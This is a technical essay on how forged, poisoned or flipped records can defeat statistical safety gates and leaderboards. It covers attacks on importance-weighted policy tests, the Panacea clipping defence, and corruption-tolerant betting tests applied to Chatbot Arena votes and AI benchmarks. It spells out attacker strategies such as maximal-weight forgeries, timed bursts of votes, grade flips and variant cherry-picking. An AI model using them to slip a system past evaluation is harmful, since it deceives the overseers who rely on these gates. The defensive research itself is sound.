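To measure how vulnerable a test is, Ozisik and Thomas suppose that the new policy is worse than the old one and that an attacker adds k forged trajectories to the dataset D. The test is secure with constant α if, for every possible way of forging them,

$$\Pr\big(L(D\text{ with }k\text{ forged records})\ge J_{\text{old}}+\alpha\big)<\delta .$$

The threshold here is J_old + α instead of the usual J_old. If the old policy scores 0.218 and α is 0.1, the evaluator has to require a lower bound L of 0.318 to keep the 5% error level. α-security gives no guarantee if the evaluator still compares L with 0.218, even if α is correct. Raising the threshold by α serves the same purpose as adding k to the recorded failures in a pass/fail gate.

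Normalised weights have no proven error level even on honest data, so the definition can't apply to them directly. Ozisik and Thomas call a test quasi-secure with constant α if

$$\Pr\big(L(D\text{ with }k\text{ forged records})\ge J_{\text{old}}+\alpha\big)\le\Pr\big(L(D)\ge J_{\text{old}}\big).$$

The attacked test with the raised threshold passes the bad policy no more often than the unattacked test with the normal threshold. If the unattacked test passes bad policies 20% of the time, a quasi-secure test may do so under attack too.

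#### The attacker's best move

The lower bound L rises with both the weight and the return of a forged record, so the best attack is to add k copies of the trajectory with the largest possible weight and a return of 1. To build this trajectory, the attacker finds the situation and action with the highest ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's, and repeats that pair for the whole trajectory. If no ratio is above 1, repeating the pair does not increase the weight.

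Adding records also makes the Hoeffding margin slightly smaller. Write this reduction, before any multiplication by w_max, as

$$\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}} .$$

With ordinary weighting, the forged records raise the average by k/(n + k) times the gap between w_max and the honest average. The gap is largest when every genuine return is zero, so the most that L can rise is

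$$\alpha_{\text{ord}}=w_{\max}\left(\Delta+\frac{k}{n+k}\right).$$

For normalised weights Ozisik and Thomas get

$$\alpha_{\text{norm}}=\Delta+\frac{k\,w_{\max}}{w_{\min}+k\,w_{\max}}$$

where w_min is the smallest possible weight. Both are upper limits. The exact constant would depend on which datasets the old policy can produce, and the evaluator doesn't know that.

One forged record among 1,500 genuine ones gives these values for the clinic, at δ = 5%:

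| | One decision (weights 0.25 and 4) | Ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighting | 0.0027 | 710 |
| Normalised weighting | 0.94 | 1.00 |

A policy can't score above 1, so a constant of 1 or more offers no useful protection. Another reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper noticed that most of its constants seemed to be that large and asked whether there was some misunderstanding. Ozisik and Thomas replied that they meant to show exactly this, because it means forged data can make the worst possible policy look like the best.

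The ordinary formula is close to k·w_max/n, which is the k/n correction for unweighted scores multiplied by the largest weight. With one decision, an evaluator could allow for ten forged records by raising the threshold by only 0.027.

The value of 0.94 for normalised weights is much too pessimistic. Ozisik and Thomas get it by assuming that one genuine record has the weight w_min and all the others have a weight of zero. But if w_min is the smallest possible weight, the total weight of n records must be at least n·w_min. Putting that total in the denominator lowers the constant from 0.94 to 0.011. This correction makes no difference with ten decisions, because a single forged record then outweighs any plausible set of genuine ones.

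### Forty-nine forged records, or one

Ozisik and Thomas tested the attack in two simulations. In the first, an agent moves through a 3 × 3 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, where it receives a reward that shrinks the longer it takes. The old policy has a true return of about 0.797 and the new one about 0.728. The second uses a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. A calculator computes the insulin dose before a meal from two settings, and a policy is a probability distribution over those settings. Each record is one pair of settings with the return it produced, and the reward penalises any departure from the best blood glucose levels. The old policy has a true return of about 0.218 and the new one about 0.145. They estimated these returns by running each policy 10,000 times.

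Each trial added k forged trajectories to 1,500 honest ones generated under the old policy, then ran the safety test. With ordinary weighting, the lower bound, averaged over 750 trials, rose above the old policy's performance once there were 49 forged trajectories, in both simulations. With normalised weights, it took one forged trajectory. The test's results changed abruptly, from passing the worse policy in about 0% of trials before the crossing to 100% after it.

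It may seem odd that two such different problems both give exactly 49. Ozisik and Thomas report the number without deriving it, but it follows from their formulas. When w_max is very large, the genuine returns and the old policy's performance are negligible beside it. The test passes when the forged records' contribution exceeds the margin, and both are proportional to w_max:

$$w_{\max}\,\frac{k}{n+k}>w_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}$$

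The largest weight cancels, leaving

$$k>\sqrt{\frac{(n+k)\ln(1/\delta)}{2}} .$$

For n = 1,500 and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is about 48.2, so 49 is the smallest whole number that satisfies the inequality. Ozisik and Thomas don't state the error level for these runs, but a level of 1% would have required 60. The inequality doesn't include either policy's performance, so even a new policy with a return of zero would pass after 49 forged records.

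Because of the square root, corrupting a larger dataset also takes a smaller share of forged trajectories. With a million genuine trajectories, 1,225 forged ones would be enough. That is 0.12% of the total, compared with 3.2% in the experiments.

Ordinary weighting is not a good defence, even though the attacker needs 49 records instead of one. Before the attack, its lower bound is around −0.03 times w_max, far below any possible performance, and the attacker needs dozens of records just to raise it to a possible value. The same low bound makes it hard for a better policy to pass the test without forged records. In one of the two simulations, the plotted lower bounds reached the order of 10²⁹ under attack, which indicates how large the weights can be.

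With normalised weights the margin is only 0.032, and one heavy record can dominate the average. Suppose the 1,500 genuine trajectories in the ten-decision clinic have their expected total weight of 1,500. A forged trajectory with a weight of about a million then has 99.9% of the total weight. Its return is 1, so the estimate is nearly 1 and the lower bound is about 0.97, whatever the genuine records contain.

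An attack on the diabetes test requires much less. If the genuine weights average one, a single forged record with a weight of about 210 lifts the bound from 0.11 to above 0.218. Each diabetes record involves only one choice of settings, so this kind of failure can occur without long trajectories if the new policy favours some settings that the old one hardly ever used.

When the weights are small, the ranking of the two methods reverses. In a typical set of 1,500 records from the clinic with one decision, where no weight exceeds 4, getting the worse policy released takes 86 forged successes on treatment B with ordinary weighting and 118 with normalised weights. Ozisik and Thomas warn against reading their results as proof that either method is generally more robust. The security constant measures how far the bound can move, but whether a test breaks also depends on how far it has to move,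 which differs greatly between the two methods.

Their comparison with real data problems is less convincing. They suggest that a badly configured insulin pump could produce 49 trajectories in a morning. That count may be right, but the attack needs 49 records that all combine the largest possible weight with a perfect return, and a faulty pump would rarely produce even one.

### Panacea

Ozisik and Thomas propose an algorithm called Panacea, which limits each record's influence by clipping. The user chooses a security constant α and supplies an upper limit k on the number of forged trajectories. Panacea calculates a cap c, replaces every weight above c with c, and runs the usual safety test. For ordinary weighting the cap is

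$$c=\frac{\alpha}{\Delta+k/(n+k)} .$$

This is the formula for α_ord solved for the largest weight. With 1,510 records, up to ten of them forged, and with δ = 5% and α = 0.1, it gives

$$c=\frac{0.1}{0.000105+0.006623}\approx 14.9 .$$

An attacker who knows about Panacea still does best by forging a record with the largest weight and the largest return, but that record now counts for at most 14.9.

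Clipping usually biases the estimate, and *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* warns that an analyst must explicitly account for this. In Panacea with ordinary weighting, the bias is safe because returns are never negative. Reducing a weight therefore cannot increase the estimate, and a lower bound on the reduced value is also a lower bound on the true one.

Other researchers clip weights only to keep estimates stable. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses logs from a health coach built on a language model to estimate how other ways of choosing tools and conversational style would have performed. It evaluates each turn separately, so each weight is a single ratio rather than a product of ratios over the conversation. It caps the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. A cap that high gives little protection against forgery, because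 ten forged records in a set of 1,500 could still raise a Hoeffding lower bound by 0.34.

#### Where it still breaks

Ozisik and Thomas repeated their experiments with Panacea, giving it the true number of forged trajectories each time. They tried up to about 150 forged trajectories, and the table shows how many it took to get the worse policy released.

| Test | Diabetes | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
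| Ordinary weights, no clipping | 49 | 49 |
| Ordinary, α = 5 | 49 | 50 |
| Ordinary, α = 1 | 53 | 55 |
| Ordinary, α = 0.5 | 59 | 68 |
| Ordinary, α = 0.1 | not reached | not reached |
| Normalised weights, no clipping | 1 | 1 |
| Normalised, α = 1 | 1 | not reached |
| Normalised, α = 0.5 | 65 | not reached |
| Normalised, α = 0.01 | 65 | not reached |

With ordinary weights and α = 0.5, Panacea raises the number of forged records needed in the diabetes simulation by only ten. At 59 forged trajectories the cap is 13.0. The forged records contribute 0.49 to the average, the genuine ones add at most 0.14 and the margin subtracts 0.40, so the bound is about 0.23 and the worse policy passes. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which is only that the policy's bound will rarely reach 0.218 + 0.5 = 0.718. The two policies differ by only 0.073, so an α of 0.5 is too large to separate them at the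 original threshold.

The jump from 1 to 65 with normalised weights looks like the best result in the table, but it has a serious catch. For normalised weights, the cap is

$$c=\frac{w_{\min}\,(\alpha-\Delta)}{k\,(1-\alpha+\Delta)} .$$

When α is 0.5 or less, c is below w_min, the smallest weight a record can have, so Panacea clips every record's weight to the same value. The weighted average is then the plain average of the old policy's returns, and the new policy no longer affects the result.

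This explanation is derived from the formula, and Ozisik and Thomas don't discuss it, but their reported numbers fit it. If the test simply averages the old policy's returns with k forged returns of 1, about 62 forged records should break it in the diabetes simulation, close to the 65 they found. The number should be the same for α = 0.5 and α = 0.01, and it is. In the grid world, breaking the test should take about 250 forged records, well beyond the range they tested. So at these settings the test resists forgery because it has stopped measuring the new policy. On data without forgeries, it compares the old policy's average return, minus a margin, with the old policy's performance, so it will reject nearly every new policy, however good.

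Much of this comes from the loose formula for α_norm. For the clinic with one decision, when k = 10 and α = 0.1, the formula gives a cap of 0.003, which makes all the weights equal. If the evaluator instead uses n·w_min as the smallest total weight, the cap rises to 4.2. No weight in the clinic is above 4, so the evaluator gets the same guarantee without clipping any weights.

#### The price for good policies

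Both new policies in the experiments were worse than the old ones, so the results don't show how often Panacea would approve a better policy. Ozisik and Thomas acknowledge that a lower cap makes the old policy more likely to stay in place.

Even with ordinary weighting, clipping can remove nearly all the evidence in the new policy's favour. In the ten-decision clinic, a cap of 14.9 makes the test secure against ten forged records. With that cap, Panacea clips only trajectories with six or more Bs, which make up 0.6% of the old policy's trajectories but would make up 97% of the new policy's. If the new policy always had a perfect return of 1, the clipped estimate would average 0.13, and subtracting the margin of 0.47 would give a negative lower bound.

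One reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas wondered whether the cap's dependence on k and α would make Panacea impractical. Ozisik and Thomas told another reviewer that the cap rises quickly as the dataset grows relative to k. That is true, but a higher cap isn't always an advantage. With 15,000 genuine records and k still at ten, the cap for α = 0.1 rises to 149 and the margin to 1.49, so no policy could realistically pass. The formula gives the highest cap compatible with α, and any lower cap is at least as secure. An evaluator with plenty of data should therefore choose a lower cap that balances the width of the margin against the bias from clipping.

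### Objections from the reviewers

All four reviewers supported publication but had doubts about the assumptions. Ozisik and Thomas suggest that users estimate a realistic limit on k from known error rates in their data pipelines, such as those of the models that extract information from text or images. For α, they recommend using domain knowledge about how far apart good and bad policies tend to be.

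Underestimating k isn't disastrous with ordinary weights, because the damage grows roughly in proportion to the number of extra forged records. If the evaluator in the earlier example allows for 10 forged records and there are 20, the lower bound can rise by 0.199 instead of 0.1. But the guarantee means very little if the user doesn't know whether k is 10 or 1,000.

Another reviewer found it odd that the analysis leaves out attacks on the data used to choose the new policy. Ozisik and Thomas answered that such attacks can make the algorithm propose bad policies more often but can't by themselves violate the safety guarantee, because any proposed policy must still pass the safety test. This is correct if the attacker can't touch the test data. An attacker who can corrupt both datasets gains more than their reply suggests, because the security constant depends on w_max, which in turn depends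 on the proposed policy. The attacker can steer the search towards a policy that favours actions the old one rarely took, which gives each forged test record more influence on the test result. Ozisik and Thomas come close to this point when they advise users choosing between two candidate policies to consider the one with the lower constant.

The same reviewer asked whether an evaluator could spot the forged trajectories. Ozisik and Thomas say that in general this isn't possible, because nobody knows exactly how the environment behaves, and rare but genuine events can look like forgeries. They accept that experts in a particular field might recognise impossible trajectories. This would be easy in the grid world, because the theoretical attack repeats one situation and one action for the whole episode, while a real agent has to move through several squares to reach the corner and its reward.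 The diabetes attack is harder to detect, since each forged record contains permitted settings and a possible return. A search for duplicates would reveal that the 49 records are identical, but small changes to the settings would hide this and barely reduce the records' weight.

Ozisik and Thomas responded to the objection that the attack may be far worse than real data problems by saying that they don't want to assume all errors are minor in uses such as intensive care. The meta-reviewer asked them to add a warning that a mathematical guarantee doesn't replace the safety requirements of a particular field. The published paper includes this warning, with the example that a diabetes treatment would still need medical oversight.

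### Later work on corrupted records

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who makes small changes to genuine records, whereas Ozisik and Thomas study forged records with extreme weights. The attacker can alter only a limited fraction of the recorded steps, each by a limited amount, so that none looks abnormal. The attacker knows the data, the new policy and the evaluator's method, and can try to get a bad policy approved or a good one rejected.

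Such changes can do a lot of damage because evaluators often don't know the old policy's probabilities and have to estimate them from the same records. Records of a doctor's past decisions, for instance, don't include the probability of each decision. Slightly changing the recorded condition of some patients changes the estimated probabilities, which changes the weights, and the errors multiply over a long trajectory. Other methods calculate the value of each state from the values of later states, so errors in later states accumulate in earlier ones.

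Lobo and colleagues rank records by influence scores to choose which ones to alter. These scores are the same kind of approximation that Broderick and colleagues use for regressions. The attacks that Lobo and colleagues found are real, but stronger ones may exist because the scores are approximate.

They attacked five estimation methods on five simulated problems, two of them medical. Altering 3% to 5% of the recorded states produced an error of more than 340% in the estimated value of the best HIV treatment policy, and more than 100% in a standard control problem where a car has to climb a hill. Normalised importance sampling was among the more robust methods. Its estimate can't leave the range of the recorded returns, which limits the error from distorted weights. One forged record broke it in the other experiments because the attacker there could insert a record with both an enormous weight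 and a perfect return.

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes later research that extends Seldonian algorithms to problems with several objectives and to environments that change over time. The paper itself addresses agents that have to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policy it returns but can't regulate one that somebody else has already trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* calls Seldonian algorithms "robust", meaning that they work without knowledge of the distribution behind the data. This robustness doesn't help against forged records, because the guarantee still requires that the records come from that distribution.

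Collecting records by running the policy under evaluation avoids large weights, because those records need no importance weights. Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, studies this case when an adversary can replace a small fraction of the observed rewards with arbitrary values. Mitra extends the analysis of medians over blocks to account for the dependence between successive observations in one long run.

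An insulin policy should not be run on patients until it has passed the safety test. Many tests of language models don't have this problem, because a new model can answer the test prompts without any user seeing the answers. If the evaluator samples those prompts in the same proportions as real use, every record has a weight of one. Evaluators still need to reweight old records when the outcome depends on how real people respond, as it does for the health coach.

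## Gates that are read while records are still arriving

In the tests described so far, the evaluator checks the records once, at a sample size chosen in advance. In many evaluations, though, people check the results while records are still arriving. A public ranking changes with every vote, and an evaluator who pays experts to grade answers may want to stop as soon as the result is clear. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) notes that people consult leaderboards many times during an evaluation, while the usual confidence intervals are valid for only one look. Visible standings also help attackers, who can wait to add a few forged records until they will have the most effect.

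Repeated looks raise the error rate even when every record is genuine. Suppose an evaluator applies the exact 1% gate after every record and releases the system the first time it passes. The gate permits no failures at 299 records, one at 473, two at 628 and three at 773. A system with a failure rate right at the 1% limit then has a 10.7% chance of passing by the 773rd record, although each look on its own has an error level of 5%. Further looks increase that chance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who watches a p-value continuously is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

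*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* puts a lower limit on how fast such errors build up. If every look has at least a 1% chance of misleading the evaluator, whatever happened at earlier looks, the chance of being misled at least once in a hundred looks is at least 63%. Checking results early is common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

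### Testing by betting

A test is anytime-valid if its error level covers all looks together, including looks whose timing depends on the data. The standard way to build one is to imagine a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. To test whether model A is better than model B, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on A before each comparison. Let xᵢ be 1 if A wins comparison i, 0 if it loses and ½ for a tie. After n comparisons the gambler's wealth is

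$$K_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1+\lambda\big(x_i-\tfrac12\big)\Big)$$

where λ, between 0 and 2, is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.2, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.1 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9, while a tie leaves it unchanged.

If A is no better than B, each factor is at most 1 on average, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If A wins 60% of the comparisons, the gambler's wealth tends to grow exponentially and typically passes 20 after about 200 records.

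Ville's inequality, from 1939, turns this into a test. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To see why, suppose the gambler stops playing on reaching 20 units. The average final wealth still can't exceed one unit. If the gambler reached 20 in more than 5% of games, those games alone would push the average above one. So an evaluator who declares A better when the wealth reaches 20 has an error level of 5%, however often they check it.

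### What a burst does

Each forged win also multiplies the wealth by 1.1, so 32 in a row take it from 1 to 21. The evaluator then announces that A is better, and genuine records that arrive later can't undo the false announcement. Fewer forgeries can also succeed by chance. Twenty forged wins raise the wealth to 6.7, and from there it has up to a 34% chance of reaching 20. When Khosravi and Huo simulated evenly matched models with 5,000 genuine records per run, 20 forged wins at the start led to a false claim in 32% of runs, and 40 did so in every run.

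Other researchers have made sequential tests more robust by allowing for a fixed share of bad data. Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, construct intervals that stay valid every time the data are checked, if at most a fraction ε of the distribution is corrupt. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) does the same for a broad class of tests. These methods suit errors that arrive at a low, steady rate, but any ε large enough to cover a burst of errors makes the test useless.

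A smaller allowance has little effect on a burst of forged wins. If an evaluator expects 20 corrupted records among 5,000, the allowance is 0.4%, and A has to beat a win rate of 50.4% instead of 50%. Twenty forged wins in a row then multiply the wealth by 6.6 instead of 6.7. In the same simulations, a simplified test of this type made a false claim in 26% of runs, even though it was given the attacker's true budget. When the attacker spread the forged wins at random, the test's error rate stayed within the guaranteed level.

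### A charge for each corrupted record

Khosravi and Huo keep the betting game but calculate how much wealth a corrupted record could have produced. This requires a cap on the bet. At λ = 2, a single loss would reduce the wealth to zero permanently, so an attacker who flipped that loss to a win could increase the wealth by an unlimited factor. With any smaller bet, one record can change the wealth only by a limited factor.

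A forged win contributes a factor of at most 1 + λ/2. Overwriting a loss with a win removes a factor of 1 − λ/2 and puts 1 + λ/2 in its place. In natural logarithms, the most that one record can add is therefore

$$c_{\text{ins}}=\ln\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)\qquad\qquad c_{\text{rep}}=\ln\frac{2+\lambda}{2-\lambda}$$

for an insertion and a replacement. At λ = 0.2 the insertion cost is 0.0953 and the replacement cost is 0.2007, slightly more than twice as much.

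Without corruption, the evaluator needs a log-wealth of ln(1/δ) to make the claim. Anything above that is a reserve, and dividing it by the cost gives the corruption tolerance:

$$T=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(\delta K_n)}{c}\right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. If the result is negative, the evaluator claims nothing.

Suppose A has won 900 of 1,500 comparisons and lost the other 600. With λ = 0.2 and δ = 5%,

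$$\ln K_n = 900\ln 1.1+600\ln 0.9=22.56$$

and subtracting ln 20 leaves 19.57. Dividing by the two costs gives a tolerance of 205 forged records or 97 flipped ones. The evaluator can publish the claim "A is better than B, unless more than 205 of these records are forgeries". If someone may have altered genuine records after seeing them, the number has to be 97. That lower figure also covers any mixture of forgeries and flips, because a forgery can never add more than a flip.

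If k records are corrupt, the observed wealth is at most e^(ck) times the wealth of a gambler who faced only genuine outcomes. For a false claim to receive a tolerance of k or more, that gambler's wealth must have reached 1/δ, which happens with probability at most δ. This proof doesn't depend on the attacker's budget or the timing of the attack. The value of c for insertions holds against attackers who act before seeing a record's true value. The value for replacements also holds against those who see it first, including those who know the whole sequence in advance, provided the bet size stays constant.

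A small bet eventually gives a larger tolerance but takes longer to reach the first claim. Since nobody knows the best size beforehand, Khosravi and Huo run 14 gamblers side by side, with bets from 1 down to 0.011. They reduce each gambler's wealth by the correction for k corrupted records at that bet size, average the results, and report the largest k at which the average still reaches 1/δ. For the 900 wins and 600 losses, this gives a tolerance of 190 forged or 91 flipped records. Using λ = 0.2 alone gives a slightly larger tolerance, but that bet size happens to suit these data.

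#### Better at some point, or better so far

Strictly, this game supports only the claim that A had an advantage over B at some point. If the models and users don't change, that means A is better. But suppose A wins 60% of the first 1,000 comparisons and 40% of all later ones, perhaps because its developer has altered it. The claim stays true, although A is now worse.

The tolerance does react to such a change. In simulations, half the runs had lost their certificate within 420 records of the switch. Khosravi and Huo give a second certificate for the claim that A has been ahead on average so far. In this example, that claim stops being true at record 2,000. The second certificate's wealth grows a little more slowly when there are many ties, and its insertion cost doesn't cover genuine records that someone overwrites unseen. To assess the current version of a system, an evaluator can also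 restart the count at a date chosen in advance.

### Why neither charge can be lower

A smaller deduction for forged records would not be safe. At λ = 0.2, if the evaluator deducted 0.09 instead of 0.0953 for each forged win, the attacker would keep a net gain of 0.0053 per forgery. After 565 forged wins, the total gain would exceed ln 20, and the evaluator would be certain to make a false claim.

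When the models are evenly matched, a flip also leaves, on average, one genuine win without a loss to balance it, so it adds about as much evidence as two forged wins. Any charge below 2c_ins therefore fails with a probability that approaches one as the budget grows.

That leaves a narrow gap, from 0.1906 to 0.2007 at λ = 0.2. Khosravi and Huo show that a charge within this gap breaks the guarantee if δ is small enough, but not that it does so at every δ. A certificate with a slightly smaller charge might therefore still be valid at δ = 5%. The charge could fall by about 5%, which hardly matters in practice.

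### The limit for any method

A cleverer test might still get more out of the same records than betting does. Khosravi and Huo's lower bound leaves little room for this. Suppose A wins each comparison with probability ½ + m, where m is its margin. Records like these could also come from two evenly matched models and an attacker. The attacker inserts forged wins at random until they make up a share 2m of the data, and the genuine records are coin tosses. The overall win rate is then

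$$2m+(1-2m)\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12+m$$

and the two sets of data have exactly the same distribution. A method that regularly claimed to withstand more than a share 2m of forged records would make the same claim in the attacker's world, where it is false. For flips the limit is m, because turning a share m of all records from losses into wins also produces the margin.

In the example with 1,500 records, the margin is 10 percentage points, so the limits are roughly 300 forged or 150 flipped records. The tolerances of 205 and 97 are about two thirds of these limits. The gap narrows with more data. In simulations with the same margin and 8,000 records, the median tolerance was 17% of records for forgeries, where the limit is 20%, and 8.3% for flips, where the limit is 10%.

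The number of records needed for a tolerance of k grows roughly as

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m^2}+\frac{k}{m}$$

up to constant factors. The first term is the price of any sequential test and the second is the price of robustness. With a margin of 5 points, Khosravi and Huo needed 807 records on average to make the claim at all, 2,462 to withstand 100 forged records and 3,879 to withstand 100 flipped ones. For models that are nearly equal the first term dominates, and a leaderboard has to collect thousands of votes before robustness even comes into question.

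### Rigging real votes

Khosravi and Huo applied the method to 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024, which cover 129 models. Clearly separated pairs withstand up to about 2,000 forged votes. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B with an average outcome of 57.7% over 14,858 votes, and the claim that the 70B model is better withstands 2,056 forged votes or 1,009 flipped ones. By contrast, Claude 3 Opus led a version of GPT-4 with 51.5% over 7,190 votes, and the claim that it is better withstands at most 11 forged votes.

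These tolerances apply to votes on one pair. Votes on the two Llama models made up 0.8% of the total, so an attacker who had to wait for the site to show that pair would need about 250,000 interactions to cast 2,057 forged votes on it. Someone who can edit the vote file needs only 1,010 changes.

The comparison of methods used three pairs of closely matched models, and an attacker tried to get the slightly weaker model in each pair declared better. Each replay drew about 6,000 votes at random from the pair's real votes. The attacker then either added forged votes in one burst at a random moment or flipped the weaker model's first losses. The table gives the share of replays that ended in a false claim, which should be at most 5%.

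| Method | 100 forged | 400 forged | 100 flipped | 400 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 95% interval, updated every 50 votes | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Betting without a charge | 22% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Betting with a fixed share of bad data | 13% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Betting with the insertion cost | 1% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Betting with the replacement cost | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

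Even without an attack, the ordinary interval made a false claim in 7% of replays, solely because it was checked repeatedly as records arrived. For anyone choosing between the two certificates, the most important result is that the one that allows for inserted records failed completely against flipped grades. A platform that relies on it has hardly any protection if its annotators can alter grades.

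These were simulated attacks on real votes, because records of actual attacks aren't public. They confirm that the mathematics works on data with uneven counts and many ties, but the researchers devised the attacker's strategies themselves.

Claims about a whole leaderboard need more evidence than a claim about one pair. With 129 models, there are 16,512 statements that one model is better than another. If all the certified statements have to be right at once, each needs up to ln 16,512 = 9.7 more units of log-wealth. Using the last 120 days of votes, the method certified 613 statements. The claim that GPT-4o is better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not among them, although on its own it would have withstood 53 forged votes. A reader who picks the most interesting pair after seeing the table should use the joint result, because the separate result assumes the pair was chosen without looking at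 the votes.

### Top scores on five benchmarks

On a benchmark, a record compares two models on one test item. The model that gets the item right wins, and the record is a tie if both are right or both are wrong. A developer who knows the items can choose which ones to train on, so the replacement cost applies. Khosravi and Huo examined models from 2025 and early 2026 on five benchmarks. The second-to-last column of the table gives the number of pairs for which the method could certify one model as better when each pair is considered alone, and the last column gives the number when the claims for all pairs are made together.

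| Benchmark | Items | Pairs of models | Certified alone | Certified together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1,000 | 105 | 60 | 42 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 446 | 105 | 55 | 36 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 105 | 67 | 38 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 1,000 | 105 | 88 | 73 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 500 | 55 | 25 | 14 |

When claims are made about all pairs of models at once, the method does not certify the top model above the runner-up on any benchmark, even if every record is genuine. Among the top five models on each benchmark, the most robust claim is that o3 beats GPT-5 on Omni-MATH, and it withstands only seven contaminated items. On SWE-bench Verified, the method could not rank any of the six best models above another, even when it compared one pair at a time.

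This reflects the size of the benchmarks more than contamination. The six best models on SWE-bench Verified scored between 72.8% and 76.8%, so 20 tasks out of 500 separate the first from the sixth. These results also depend on treating the items as a random sample from a larger population, which is debatable when the items were selected by hand.

The largest joint tolerance on these five benchmarks is 279 forged items, for a claim that a model beats GPT-5.1 on MMLU-Pro. The evaluators at Stanford had run GPT-5.1 with its default setting, which turns reasoning off, and it scored 57.9%, against 86.3% for the older GPT-5. The certificate is correct for the model as they ran it. It doesn't support the same claim about GPT-5.1 with reasoning on, because the tolerance covers up to 279 forged records and this one setting affected 1,000.

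### What a finished set of records can show

A complete set of records also supports a claim that involves no probability. Let D be the number of wins minus the number of losses. If fewer than D of the records are forged insertions, the genuine records still contain more wins than losses. If fewer than D/2 are replacements, the original values also contain more wins than losses. The 900 wins and 600 losses give D = 300, so A still leads in the genuine data if up to 299 records were inserted or up to 149 were flipped.

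These counts are larger than the tolerances of 205 and 97 because they concern only which model was ahead on these particular records. The tolerances also have to allow for luck, since they concern which model is better in general. For example, the leader on SWE-bench Verified solved 20 more tasks than the sixth-best model. It would still be ahead on the benchmark with 19 forged items, but a 20-task lead is too small to show that it is the better programmer.

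The count for replacements is too pessimistic when contamination changes only one model's answer, because it can then turn a loss into a tie or a tie into a win, but not a loss into a win. In that case, the lead survives up to D − 1 contaminated items.

Khosravi and Huo also compared their tolerance with an ordinary reversal count, the number of forged records that a 95% interval calculated once at the end can absorb. On the Arena pairs with tolerances above 500, theirs was 90% to 97% of the ordinary count, so protecting against repeated looks and well-timed bursts lowers the tolerance only slightly when models are clearly separated. The reduction is larger for close pairs. By the ordinary count, Gemini 1.5 Pro's lead over Claude 3 Opus would absorb 19 forged votes, but the sequential method doesn't certify that lead at all.

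### The price of picking the best variant

If a developer tests several private variants and publishes the best, as some did on Arena, the chance of a false claim rises with the number of variants. Raising the threshold from 1/δ to V/δ, where V is the number of variants, corrects for this. The correction works because the average of the V gamblers' wealths is itself the wealth of a fair game, and that average reaches at least 1/δ if any one gambler reaches V/δ.

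The correction subtracts only ln V from the evidence. For 27 variants that is 3.3, which is about as much as 35 forged records add at λ = 0.2. In the example with 900 wins, the tolerance falls from 205 to 170 forged records, or from 97 to 81 flipped ones. In simulations where none of the 27 variants was better than their opponent, the best variant produced a false claim 52% of the time without the correction and 2.5% of the time with it.

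The correction grows only with the logarithm of the number of variants, V, so testing 270 variants instead of 27 would increase it by the equivalent of 24 forged records. The developer still has to commit to an upper limit on V in advance. A platform that doesn't know how many variants a developer has tested can't apply the correction, and Khosravi and Huo see this as an argument for registering variants before testing them.

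### Extending the method to rare harms

Sequential safety tests already exist for genuine records. *agent-risk* (2026) describes one for changes to AI agents. If every episode's chance of harm is at or above the limit, the test approves the change with probability at most δ. Khosravi and Huo test only whether one model beats another, so their threshold is always one half. The calculations below extend their argument to a safety gate and don't appear in their paper.

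The betting game itself works for any threshold. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, use the factor 1 + λ(x − q) to test whether a mean is q. For a release gate, let x be 1 for a safe record and 0 for a harmful one, and set q to 1 − τ, the lowest acceptable safe rate. A safe record then multiplies the wealth by 1 + λτ and a harmful one by 1 − λ(1 − τ). The proof above compares only such factors, so it carries over with the costs

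$$c_{\text{ins}}=\ln(1+\lambda\tau)\qquad\qquad c_{\text{rep}}=\ln\frac{1+\lambda\tau}{1-\lambda(1-\tau)}$$

For small bets these are close to λτ and λ, so hiding one failure has about the same effect as 1/τ forged passes. That is two passes at a threshold of one half, as before, about 100 when the required safe rate is 99%, and about 1,000 when it is 99.9%. The reason is the same as for flipped votes. A system at the 1% limit has 99 safe records for every failure, so hiding that failure leaves all 99 with nothing to offset them.

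The size of the bet matters more here than in a ranking. This table shows how many records without a recorded failure the gate needs at τ = 1% and δ = 5%.

| Bet λ | No corruption | Up to 3 hidden failures | Forged passes equal to one hidden failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,998 | 3,314 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 601 | 1,015 | 138 |
| 0.7 | 430 | 941 | 170 |
| 0.9 | 335 | 1,080 | 248 |

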